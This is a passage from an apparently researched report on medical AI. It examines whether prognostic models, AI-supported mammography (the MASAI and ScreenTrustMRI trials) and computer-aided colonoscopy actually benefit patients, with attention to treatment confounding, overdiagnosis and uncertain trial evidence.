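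Esteva and colleagues tested the models on a fifth of the men, kept out of the training data. The AUROC for predicting spread to distant parts of the body within five years was 0.84, compared with 0.74 for the risk groups American doctors normally use. For death from prostate cancer within ten years, it was 0.77, compared with 0.68. For death from any cause, it was only 0.65, compared with 0.59. By the end of follow-up, 3,404 of the men had died, many presumably from causes a prostate biopsy can't reveal.

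The model has since performed well in other trials. *External validation of a digital pathology-based multimodal artificial intelligence-derived prognostic model* (Parker, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 3,167 men with more advanced disease. Among men whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes or beyond, 11% of the quarter with the highest scores died of prostate cancer within five years, compared with 3% of the rest. In 2026, British researchers tested it on 1,797 men from a radiotherapy trial with a median follow-up of 14.3 years (ecancer, *ASCO GU 2026*, 2026). It predicted recurrence and spread better than standard criteria, according to Klaassen's *ASCO GU 2026* (2026).

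However, all the men in Esteva and colleagues' data had radiotherapy. A man cured by radiotherapy and a man whose cancer would never have spread anyway are both labeled "no metastasis". The model can therefore pick out men who are likely to do badly despite radiotherapy and may need more treatment, but it can't pick out men who never needed any.

To learn which prostate cancers would be fatal without treatment, researchers would have to follow men whose doctors left the cancer alone. The closest data come from trials such as ProtecT, but only about 16 of the men monitored in ProtecT died of prostate cancer within 15 years, far too few to train a model. Many of the other monitored men eventually had treatment.

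Training on outcomes would be even harder for thyroid cancer. At the death rate of Korean patients diagnosed in 2013, about 38 of 10,000 patients would die of the disease over five years. Nearly all Korean patients had surgery, so their records also contain few examples of untreated tumours. Breast cancer causes many more deaths, but doctors also treat nearly all invasive cases. If a developer labelled every survivor's tumour as harmless, the model would learn that dangerous but curable tumours are harmless.

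Waiting for outcomes also means training on data from older medical practice. The men in the five prostate trials enrolled between 1992 and 2008, and doctors have since changed how they grade tumours. Men classed as low-risk in one of these trials resemble today's intermediate-risk patients.

### When treatment changes the label

Suppose an aggressive lesion kills 50% of patients if untreated and 10% if treated, while a milder lesion kills 12% if untreated and 6% if treated. A hospital can treat only one group, so its doctors sensibly treat the patients with aggressive lesions.

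| | Risk of death untreated | Risk of death treated | Deaths in the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive lesion | 50% | 10% | 10% (all treated) |
| Milder lesion | 12% | 6% | 12% (none treated) |

A model trained on the recorded deaths will rank the aggressive lesion as safer. This ranking is correct for past patients, but it holds only while doctors keep treating aggressive lesions. If the hospital moves treatment to the group with the higher predicted risk, deaths among 1,000 patients of each kind will rise from 220 to 560. More records of the same kind wouldn't help, since none of them would show an untreated aggressive lesion.

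Something similar nearly happened with pneumonia. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a model from the 1990s that researchers hoped would identify patients who could safely stay at home. The model predicted a low risk of death for patients with asthma because such patients had often received intensive hospital care, which had kept them alive. Sending them home would probably have raised their risk well above the prediction.

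Adding treatment to a model's inputs doesn't solve the problem. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a hypothetical woman who smokes into PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke based on more than 400,000 patients in New Zealand. Her predicted five-year risk was 11% if she took blood pressure medication and 8% if she didn't. The medication is unlikely to be the cause of the higher risk. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk, and the model didn't include that history.

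### Accurate predictions that harm patients

In the lesion example, the model's AUROC would fall from 0.53 to 0.23 after the hospital changed its policy, so anyone who checked would notice. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can also harm patients while its AUROC stays the same or rises.

Their example is radiotherapy to relieve the symptoms of terminal cancer. A hospital wants to spare some patients the side effects, so it reserves radiotherapy for those with the longest survival predicted by a model. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it would help most. The numbers below are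 invented to illustrate this effect.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Fast-growing: alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients have died within six months, and the model looks better because the two groups now differ more. In simulations that did not assume extreme treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

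A model's accuracy can also fall because the model helps patients. If it flags high-risk patients who previously went untreated, and treatment then saves many of them, their death rate moves closer to that of low-risk patients and the AUROC falls. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw the model even though it was saving lives.

Checking whether the predicted probabilities still match outcomes is no safer. Suppose a model gives a group of patients a 40% risk of death, and 40% of them die both before and after doctors start using it. Any changes the doctors made to this group's treatment did not affect its overall risk. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities are accurate in both periods has not improved treatment decisions.

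The proofs cover a simple setting, in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, but doctors do use predictions this way. For example, some prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile.

Such a policy can also make its own mistakes hard to detect. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a rule that denies a form of mechanical lung support to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. If the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group, they stop receiving the support and more of them may die. Later improvements in the technology might have saved them, but the hospital's data would never show it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that it is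 harder to learn from the records even when the prediction doesn't change the outcome. If doctors withhold treatment from a patient who would have died anyway and from one whom treatment would have saved, the two look the same in the records.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, or learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. Either could help, but doctors probably had reasons for treating those patients, who may have been healthier in ways nobody recorded.

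### Who will die and who will benefit

A patient's risk of death and the benefit of treating that patient are different quantities. For patients with characteristics x, the treatment effect is the difference between two risks:

benefit(x) = risk if untreated(x) − risk if treated(x).

In the lesion example, the benefit of treatment is 40 percentage points for the aggressive lesion and 6 for the milder one, so a model that estimated benefit would rank them correctly. For an overdiagnosed patient, the risk of death from the disease is zero with or without treatment, so the benefit is zero, or negative if treatment can kill.

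Nobody can observe the same patient's risk of death both with and without treatment, but a randomised trial can compare the two risks between groups. Treatment is assigned at random, so the groups are alike on average, and the difference between their death rates estimates the effect of treatment. Developers can then check whether the difference is larger among patients whom a model selects.

Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*, did this with a model related to Esteva and colleagues'. They trained it to estimate how much a man would gain from adding short-term hormone therapy to radiotherapy. The training data came from two trials, one in which everyone had hormone therapy and one in which nobody did, so the comparison in training was not randomised. They then tested the model on 1,594 men from another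 trial, which had randomly assigned them to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy.

| Cancer spread within 15 years | Radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men the model expected to benefit (34%) | 14.4% | 4.0% | 10.5 points |
| Other men (66%) | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.5 points |

Among men who did not receive hormone therapy, those the model selected had a higher risk than the rest. Among men who did receive it, those selected had a lower risk, although this difference could be due to chance. A model trained only on men who had received hormone therapy might therefore have ranked those who needed it most as the safest. Spratt and colleagues found no clear sign that the benefit for overall survival differed between the groups. Several of them worked for Artera, the company that developed the test. A further trial would have to determine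 whether patients do better when doctors use it.

Risk is sometimes a good enough guide to benefit. If a treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion, the patients at highest risk gain the most. In *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Prediction of Abiraterone Efficacy*, Parker, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a risk-prediction model to score 1,137 men in two randomised trials of abiraterone, a stronger hormone drug. The drug raised the share of men alive without metastasis after five years from 62% to 81% among those with very high scores, and from 82% to 84% among the others. This is good evidence, although the researchers planned the analysis after the trials had ended.

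The figures for deaths are less clear. The Institute of Cancer Research's *ASCO 2025* (2025) reports that abiraterone cut the five-year risk of death from 17% to 9% in the high-score group and from 7% to 4% in the low-score group. The institute says the reduction in the low-score group is not statistically or clinically significant, and concludes that these men could do without the drug. But the proportional reduction is nearly the same in both groups. If the low-score reduction is real, treating 33 low-score men would prevent one death, compared with 12 or 13 high-score men. Some low-score men might accept the drug's side effects for a benefit of that size.

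Detecting such differences takes many patients. With two subgroups of equal size, a trial needs about four times as many participants to detect a difference between their treatment effects as to detect an overall effect of the same size, because the difference has four times the variance. Sayan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied only 81 men in *A Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Model to Guide Use of Whole-Pelvic Radiation Therapy*. Irradiating the whole pelvis instead of the prostate alone was associated with about half as many PSA relapses within five years, both in men with high scores and in the rest. They could not tell whether the score predicted who would benefit, and estimated that finding out would take about 500 men. Metastases and deaths were too rare to analyse reliably.

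Ordinary records contain far more patients, but using them requires strong assumptions. The records must include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. They must also include both treated and untreated patients of each kind, a condition the hospital in the lesion example doesn't meet at all. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantified treatment effect at the individual level is more indicative*, used observational data to estimate which men would benefit from prostate surgery. They gave more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them, so a man with a 20% chance of receiving the treatment he got counted five times. This balances the recorded factors between the treatment groups. If surgeons also preferred fitter men, and the records didn't capture fitness, surgery would still look better than it was.

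The relevant effect of screening is the difference between a person's risk of death with and without the test. In ERSPC, screening averted about 160 prostate cancer deaths, but nobody knows which men those were, so a model would have to use small differences in death rates between groups of men to predict who benefits.

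## In mammography, does AI prevent harm or only find more cancers?

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and many programmes are short of radiologists. In 2021, researchers led by Kristina Lång at Lund University in Sweden began MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a randomised trial in which software took over part of this work. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes it as the largest study so far of AI in cancer screening. The researchers did not compare deaths, but they counted the cancers that surfaced after a normal mammogram as well as those that screening found, which makes MASAI more informative than studies of detection alone.

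### How MASAI worked

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites in south-west Sweden to one of two ways of reading their mammograms, and later excluded 19 of them. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The women in both groups had the same examination.

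In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported what the screening found. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) added the interval cancers from the next two years.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
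| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Of these, invasive / in situ | 270 / 68 | 217 / 45 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Of these, invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In situ cancers are stage 0 tumours. Screening found 29% more cancers per woman in the AI group, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. They recalled 83 more women in that group and found 76 more cancers, so there were only seven more false alarms (772 compared with 765).

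The trial was mainly designed to check that AI-supported reading was not much worse than double reading. The researchers decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported reading passed narrowly, because the upper limit of 1.18 was just below the 1.20 threshold. This result is useful for programmes with too few radiologists, and it holds whether or not the extra cancers were dangerous.

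The trial is weaker evidence that AI prevents interval cancers. The confidence interval for the change in their rate runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. According to ecancer's report, AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years, but that figure covers only interval cancers. Including cancers found by screening, women in the AI group had 18% more diagnoses. Gommers and colleagues were more careful. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes their statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". A trial with these rates would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

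### Sixty-five extra cancers

In the published counts, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group and there were 11 fewer interval cancers, so 65 more women were diagnosed in total (420 compared with 355). If the extra detection had prevented no interval cancers, the AI group would have had 93 of them instead of 82, and sensitivity would have been 338/(338 + 93), or 78.4%. Sensitivity would therefore still have risen by about 4.6 percentage points, compared with the actual rise of 6.7.

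The incidence method (1 − I/E) gives a less impressive comparison. Randomisation makes E, the number of cancers expected without screening, about the same in both groups, so any difference in sensitivity must come from I, the number of interval cancers. If E were 250 in each group, sensitivity would be 63% with two radiologists and 67% with AI. The improvement was statistically significant by the usual method (p = 0.031) but would not be by the incidence method, because the difference in interval cancers was not significant (p = 0.41).

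The 65 extra cancers probably include some that AI only found earlier and some that are overdiagnosed, and two years of follow-up can't separate the two. If all 65 were overdiagnosed, AI would have added about 1.2 overdiagnoses per 1,000 women screened. Allowing for chance, the surplus could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 120 cancers.

The next round of screening would help distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis, provided radiologists read everyone's mammograms in the same way. If AI had only brought diagnoses forward by a couple of years, radiologists should then find about 65 more cancers in the control group than in the AI group. If the control group never catches up, as in the Mayo Lung Project, overdiagnosis becomes the likelier explanation.

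This comparison can mislead in two ways. If radiologists keep using AI for the AI group only, they will again find some cancers early in that group, and a surplus will remain even if nobody is overdiagnosed. And if the control group catches up, some of the cancers could still be harmless, because the second mammogram can reveal harmless cancers that radiologists missed on the first. Lång says studies of future rounds with the same women will help show the long-term benefits and risks. But Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also quotes her as saying that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, which may make it hard to keep a comparison group screened without AI.

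### Which cancers made up the surplus?

*Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an earlier study of cancers that AI and human readers identified, argues that researchers should check whether AI finds aggressive, potentially fatal cancers early and whether it finds too many in situ or otherwise "minimal" ones. The MASAI papers contain enough detail for a rough check of both.

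Among the subtypes of invasive breast cancer, luminal A tumours usually grow slowly and have a good outlook, while the others tend to be more aggressive. The table shows the differences between the AI and control groups, calculated from the published counts. The "other invasive" row is mostly luminal A, but may include tumours with no recorded subtype.

| | Found by screening | Interval cancers | Total |
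|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive, not luminal A | 21 more | 16 fewer | 5 more |
| Other invasive | 32 more | 2 more | 34 more |
| In situ | 23 more | 3 more | 26 more |
| All | 76 more | 11 fewer | 65 more |

The first row shows what we would hope to see from a useful test. Screening found more aggressive cancers, fewer of them appeared afterwards, and the total hardly changed, so there can have been little overdiagnosis. In the next two rows, which cover slower-growing cancers, screening found 55 more cancers without a matching fall in interval cancers. These rows account for 60 of the surplus of 65. Overdiagnosis would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't prove that the cancers were harmless, because slow growth also produces long lead times.

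The reduction in aggressive interval cancers in the first row may be partly due to chance. There were 43 in the AI group and 59 in the control group, a reduction of 27%, but a rough confidence interval runs from a 51% reduction to an 8% increase. Chance may also partly explain the difference in interval cancers larger than two centimetres, of which there were 38 in the AI group and 48 in the control group. Gommers and colleagues present both comparisons as descriptive. If the reduction in aggressive interval cancers is real, AI-supported reading prevented one for about every 3,300 women screened.

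Lång told ecancer that AI-supported screening improved early detection, "which led to fewer aggressive or advanced cancers" between screens. The numbers don't support that much certainty. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this to suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. But an overdiagnosed invasive cancer is also likely to be small and confined to the breast, so we can't use these features to tell which explanation is right.

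The grade of the in situ cancers is better evidence for the panel's view. Hernström and colleagues found that 12 of the 23 extra in situ cancers had the highest nuclear grade, meaning their cells looked most abnormal, and that the number with the lowest grade did not increase. High-grade in situ cancers are more likely to become invasive. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* raises the concern about overdiagnosis but describes some of the extra in situ cancers as low-grade, which doesn't fit the finding on grade. Its other example is stronger. Screening found 21% more luminal A cancers in the AI group, but interval cancers of that type did not become less common.

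The in situ cancers also show that sensitivity reveals little about this problem. Screening found about 50% more of them in the AI group, yet measured sensitivity for them was about 91% with AI and 92% without. In situ cancers that radiologists miss rarely surface as interval cancers, so they are rarely counted as misses.

Other specialists mostly worry about whether the results will last and apply elsewhere. In Hall's *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026), Wendie Berg calls MASAI "an excellent use case for AI" but points out that it covered a single round of screening. Amy Patel notes that most American mammograms have only one reader, so AI wouldn't be replacing a second radiologist there. The trial also used one AI system and one make of mammography machine, and its radiologists had moderate to high experience. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical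 trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, calls the reduction in interval cancers clinically relevant but adds that the researchers had not evaluated long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

### Cancers that mammograms don't show

Better reading can prevent only some interval cancers, because many leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in 37 (31%). In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used 3D mammograms from 46 women, radiologists judged that 8 of the cancers had been missed outright, another 10 had shown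 slight but significant signs, and 19 had shown no signs. An AI model marked the right place in 16 of the 46 and the wrong place in 11.

If about 30% of the 93 interval cancers in MASAI's control group had been visible, a perfect reader could have prevented about 28. Preventing 11 would be a good share of those, which makes a real reduction of around 12% believable even though the trial couldn't confirm it. These reviews may overstate what is possible in practice, because it is easier to see a faint sign when you know the woman later had cancer.

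Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) finds many tumours that mammograms miss, but it is expensive and there aren't enough trained staff to offer it to everyone. Researchers at the Karolinska Institute and its university hospital in Stockholm tried using AI to decide who should have it. According to AuntMinnie, their program, AISmartDensity, combines three models, which estimate a woman's underlying risk of cancer, how well her breast tissue could hide a tumour, and whether her mammogram contains suspicious signs.

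The randomised trial of this approach, ScreenTrustMRI, appeared in *The Lancet* in November 2026. According to *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar* (Gudmundsson, 2026), the program scored the mammograms of 59,810 women whom radiologists had given a normal result. It classed 4,555 of them (7.6%) as high-risk, and 1,315 of these took part. The researchers offered an MRI scan to a randomly chosen group of the participants, and the rest had ordinary screening.

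The researchers then counted the women who had an "early detection failure" over 27 months, meaning an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres, or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) gives the rates as 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without, or about 3 women with MRI and 17 or 18 without. These counts are small, but a gap this wide is very unlikely to be due to chance.

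Nearly all of the difference in this composite endpoint came from interval cancers, which fell by 19.4 per 1,000. An earlier report on the trial, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024), called the same composite "advanced breast cancer". The newer name is more accurate because the composite includes interval cancers of any size.

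As with the incidence method, overdiagnosis can't make this endpoint look better, because a harmless small tumour that MRI finds does not count as a failure. For the same reason, the endpoint can't measure how much overdiagnosis MRI caused.

The earlier report by Salim and colleagues suggests the possible scale. They found 64 cancers per 1,000 MRI examinations. MRI reduced early detection failures by about 21 per 1,000, so roughly two thirds of the cancers it found would probably not have become failures within 27 months. The next mammogram would have caught some of these while they were still small, and others would have been found later or not at all. To estimate the surplus, we would need to compare total cancers in each group, including the small ones found at the next mammogram.

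False alarms are another downside. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* that MRI produced about 80 false positives per 1,000 screens in women with extremely dense breasts.

### Did the AI choose the right women?

Every participant in ScreenTrustMRI had a high AI score, so the trial tested the effect of MRI in women selected by AI but did not compare AI with other ways of selecting them. MRI might also reduce early detection failures in women chosen by breast density, by family history or at random.

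There is good indirect evidence for the program. Early detection failed in just under 3 per 1,000 women with low scores, who were not part of the randomised comparison. Even a perfect scan could therefore have prevented no more than 3 failures per 1,000 in that group, whereas MRI prevented 21 per 1,000 among high-scoring participants. MRI prevented one failure for every 47 high-scoring women offered it, but at least 330 low-scoring women would have to be offered MRI to prevent one.

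The program still leaves out many women who will have a late diagnosis. If the high-scoring women who stayed out of the trial had the same risk as the control group, the 4,555 high-scoring women would have had about 119 failures without MRI, and the 55,255 low-scoring women about 155. More than half of all failures would then occur in the low-scoring women, who never received the offer, because there are so many of them.

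Strand and colleagues compare their trial, ScreenTrustMRI, with DENSE, an earlier trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI prevented 4.1 interval cancers per 1,000 women in DENSE and 19.4 in ScreenTrustMRI. It also found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 examinations in DENSE, about a quarter of the rate in ScreenTrustMRI. This suggests that the AI program selects women for MRI better than density does, but the two trials recruited different women in different places. Only 29% of the high-scoring women joined ScreenTrustMRI, and those who did may have had more reason to worry about cancer. A direct test would randomly assign women to selection by AI or by density, with the same number of scans in each group.

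The researchers say they need longer follow-up to learn whether the women offered MRI will live longer. Another study, described in AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026), found that MRI detected more early-stage cancers than mammography in high-risk women but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancers. Хусаинов's *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди* (2026), a Russian medical news report, adds that ScreenTrustMRI took place at a single hospital and that two of its authors co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging. Regulators have not yet approved the program for ordinary use.

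### Larger studies

Several programmes have introduced AI outside randomised trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (PRAIM), the largest study of this kind, covered more than 460,000 women in Germany's national programme. Screening with AI found about 18% more cancers, and the positive predictive value of a recall was about 20% higher. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the women screened with it may have differed from the others. In Denmark, researchers compared screening before and after the introduction of AI. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel reports that detection rose by 17%, while false positives fell by 32% and the number of readings by 34%.

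The fall in false positives in Denmark is a direct benefit, because fewer healthy women had further tests. Detection rose in both countries, as it did in MASAI, so AI probably helps radiologists find more cancers in ordinary practice. But overdiagnosis would raise both the detection rate and the positive predictive value, so these studies add little evidence about whether the extra diagnoses help patients.

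Larger randomised trials could provide stronger evidence. The British government announced the EDITH trial in February 2025, with plans to test several AI systems at 30 sites and include nearly 700,000 women. British women have a mammogram every three years, which gives missed cancers more time to surface than they had in MASAI. EDITH might therefore be able to confirm a 12% reduction in interval cancers, if the researchers count them and compare similar numbers of women screened with and without AI.

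The PRISM trial in the United States is designed to randomise several hundred thousand mammograms to reading by a radiologist with or without AI. Because one radiologist reads each mammogram in both groups, the trial could show whether AI still helps when it doesn't replace a second radiologist, which MASAI could not show.

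## What follows when AI finds more polyps during colonoscopy?

Unlike mammography, colonoscopy can prevent cancer as well as detect it. A doctor passes a camera through the bowel and removes any polyps, which are small growths on its lining. Some polyps are adenomas, benign tumours from which most bowel cancers develop. According to *A Multi-Centre Study to Risk Stratify Colorectal Polyp Surveillance Patients*, 30% to 40% of people over 60 have adenomas, but 90% of adenomas never turn into cancer. Doctors can't reliably tell which ones will, so they remove nearly all of them. Much of this is overtreatment, but if AI helps doctors remove more of the adenomas that would have become cancerous, fewer people should later develop bowel cancer.

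Developers train computer-aided detection software on large collections of colonoscopy images and videos with the polyps marked. During an examination, the software analyses the camera's live video and draws a coloured box around anything that resembles a polyp, as the University of Oslo describes. Some systems also sound an alert. The doctor then decides whether the box contains a polyp and whether to remove it.

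### Why doctors count adenomas

The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. *Application of Artificial Intelligence in the Detection and Differentiation of Colon Polyps* reports that the rate ranged from 7% to 53% among doctors. Differences between their patients are unlikely to explain such a wide range.

Patients of endoscopists with higher adenoma detection rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer after the examination. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites research that linked each additional percentage point to a 3% lower risk. Professional societies have therefore made the rate a measure of quality, with a benchmark of at least 35%.

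The link between higher adenoma detection rates and fewer cancers comes from comparing doctors. A doctor who finds many adenomas probably also inspects the bowel more thoroughly and removes polyps more completely, which would prevent cancers regardless of how many tiny adenomas the doctor finds. Software can raise the detection rate without changing either habit.

Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 37 of 100 patients, and software then reveals one tiny adenoma in each of 8 others. The detection rate rises from 37% to 45%. If each percentage-point increase meant 3% fewer later cancers, we would expect about 22% fewer (1 − 0.97^8). But if none of the 8 tiny adenomas would ever have become malignant, the number of cancers will stay the same.

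Even among human endoscopists, the link between detection rates and later cancers may weaken when detection rates are high. Hsu and colleagues cite a study of a screening programme in which higher detection rates were associated with fewer later cancers overall, but the risk did not differ significantly among the three groups of endoscopists with the highest rates.

### What the extra polyps are

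The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy based its advice on 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. The table shows the pooled results from *Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance*, by Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues. Advanced adenomas are at least 10 mm across or look particularly abnormal under the microscope. Serrated lesions are another kind of polyp that can become cancer.

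| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Patients with an advanced adenoma or advanced serrated lesion | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a polyp of a harmless type | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas per 100 colonoscopies | 65 | 87 |
| Advanced adenomas per 100 colonoscopies | 12 | 13 |

Doctors using AI found 22 more adenomas per 100 colonoscopies, but only about one of those 22 was advanced. Among adenomas found without AI, 12 of every 65 were advanced. Most of the extra growths measure 5 mm or less, according to *Beyond diagnostic accuracy* (Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas, 2026).

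The software helps doctors see adenomas they would otherwise miss. In six trials that measured this directly, the share of adenomas missed fell from 35% to 16%. It may also help them find a few more of the dangerous ones. The rise from 11.5% to 12.7% in the second row was statistically significant, although the rise in advanced adenomas in the last row was not. The endoscopists knew when they were using the software, which may have made them search harder. Bretthauer and colleagues also report signs that trials with disappointing results went unpublished.

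### Trials with smaller gains

*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of 48 trials, which vary widely. In a German trial of 1,627 patients, the detection rate was 41% with the software and 39% without it. In a Japanese trial of 998 patients, it was 51% with the software and 55% without it. The improvement was larger in a British trial, from 49% to 57%, and in a Danish one, from 47% to 59%. The average improvement was about the same when Shinozaki and colleagues included only trials from 2023 to 2025. The software therefore probably does raise the detection rate on average, but an individual hospital can't count on an increase.

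Results for advanced adenomas are more discouraging in people who have colonoscopy because a stool test found blood. These people are more likely to have dangerous growths, so they should gain the most from a better examination. According to the National Cancer Institute, the Spanish CADILLAC trial enrolled more than 3,000 of them, and its 64 endoscopists found somewhat more small polyps with the software but no more advanced growths. Puig and Pellisé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, describe a similar result from an Italian trial of more than 1,000 people. They suggest that skilled endoscopists already find most of the advanced growths, so the software can add little.

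Hsu and colleagues ran their trial at four Taiwanese hospitals where detection rates were already above 50%. Nearly two thirds of the 1,356 people analysed had a positive stool test. Endoscopists found adenomas in 58.5% of patients with the software and 53.3% without it. The confidence interval for the difference was −0.1 to 10.5 percentage points, so the trial doesn't confirm a gain or rule out one as large as the pooled 8 points. It also had fewer participants than planned. About three quarters of the extra adenomas were tiny, and both groups had nearly the same number of advanced adenomas (0.26 and 0.24 per colonoscopy).

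The additional adenomas changed some patients' follow-up. Under American guidelines, 10.4% of patients in the software group were due another colonoscopy in three to five years, compared with 7.2% in the other group. Among patients with a positive stool test, the figures were 13.2% and 7.3%. Under European guidelines, the share due to return after three years was almost the same in both groups (18.4% and 17.9%).

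The difference arises because the American guidelines, unlike the European ones, shorten the interval for people with three or four small adenomas. Finding one more 3 mm adenoma can therefore bring an American patient back years earlier. In a simulation, Lui (2023) also found that widespread use of the software would increase demand for follow-up colonoscopies, particularly under the American guidelines. Changing the follow-up rules could avoid much of this burden, and the American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) says they should be reassessed.

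Doctors may also come to depend on the software. Puig and Pellisé cite an observational study in which endoscopists who had used AI routinely found adenomas less often when they worked without it. If this happened during a trial in which the same doctors worked with and without the software, it would exaggerate the software's benefit. There was no sign of such a decline in the Taiwan trial, where the detection rate without software was 52.9% in the first half and 53.7% in the second.

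### From polyps to cancers

None of the pooled trials measured whether the software prevents cancer, so the guideline panels relied on a simulation. *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence* (Hassan, Repici and colleagues, 2025) simulated groups of 100,000 Europeans aged 60 to 69 over ten years. It compared outcomes with and without the software, both for people who had a single screening colonoscopy and for people who had a stool test every two years, with a colonoscopy if the test was positive.

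They built the simulation from several kinds of evidence:

- The randomised trials provided the increase in the adenoma detection rate.
- An observational study of endoscopists provided the link between detection rates and later cancers.
- NordICC, a large randomised trial of colonoscopy screening, provided the effect of screening on cancer incidence.
- Nordic cancer registries provided survival after diagnosis.

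They also assumed that everyone attended both screening and follow-up.

The second input matters most here because the researchers in effect assumed that an endoscopist whose detection rate rises because of software prevents as many cancers as one who reaches the same rate by skill. This assumption builds in a benefit, so the simulation can't show whether removing the additional tiny adenomas prevents cancer.

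For people having a screening colonoscopy, the model predicts that the software reduces bowel cancers over ten years from 82 to 71 per 10,000. The whole reduction comes from cancers diagnosed after the colonoscopy, which fall from 34 to 23. Bowel cancer deaths fall from 15 to 13. The number of people who need follow-up colonoscopy rises from 2,645 to 3,280, with no clear increase in bleeding or bowel perforation.

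The *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy*, by Sultan and colleagues, uses the same results: 11 fewer cancers, 2 fewer deaths and 635 more intensive follow-up colonoscopies per 10,000 people. That is about 58 extra people in follow-up for each cancer averted (635/11) and about 320 for each death averted (635/2).

These ratios are very uncertain because the interval for cancers runs from 35 fewer to 17 more, and the interval for deaths from 10 fewer to 18 more. If the software prevented 35 cancers, only 18 extra people would be in follow-up for each one, whereas all 635 would have the additional examinations without benefit if it prevented none. The increase in follow-up is much more certain, with an interval of 582 to 688.

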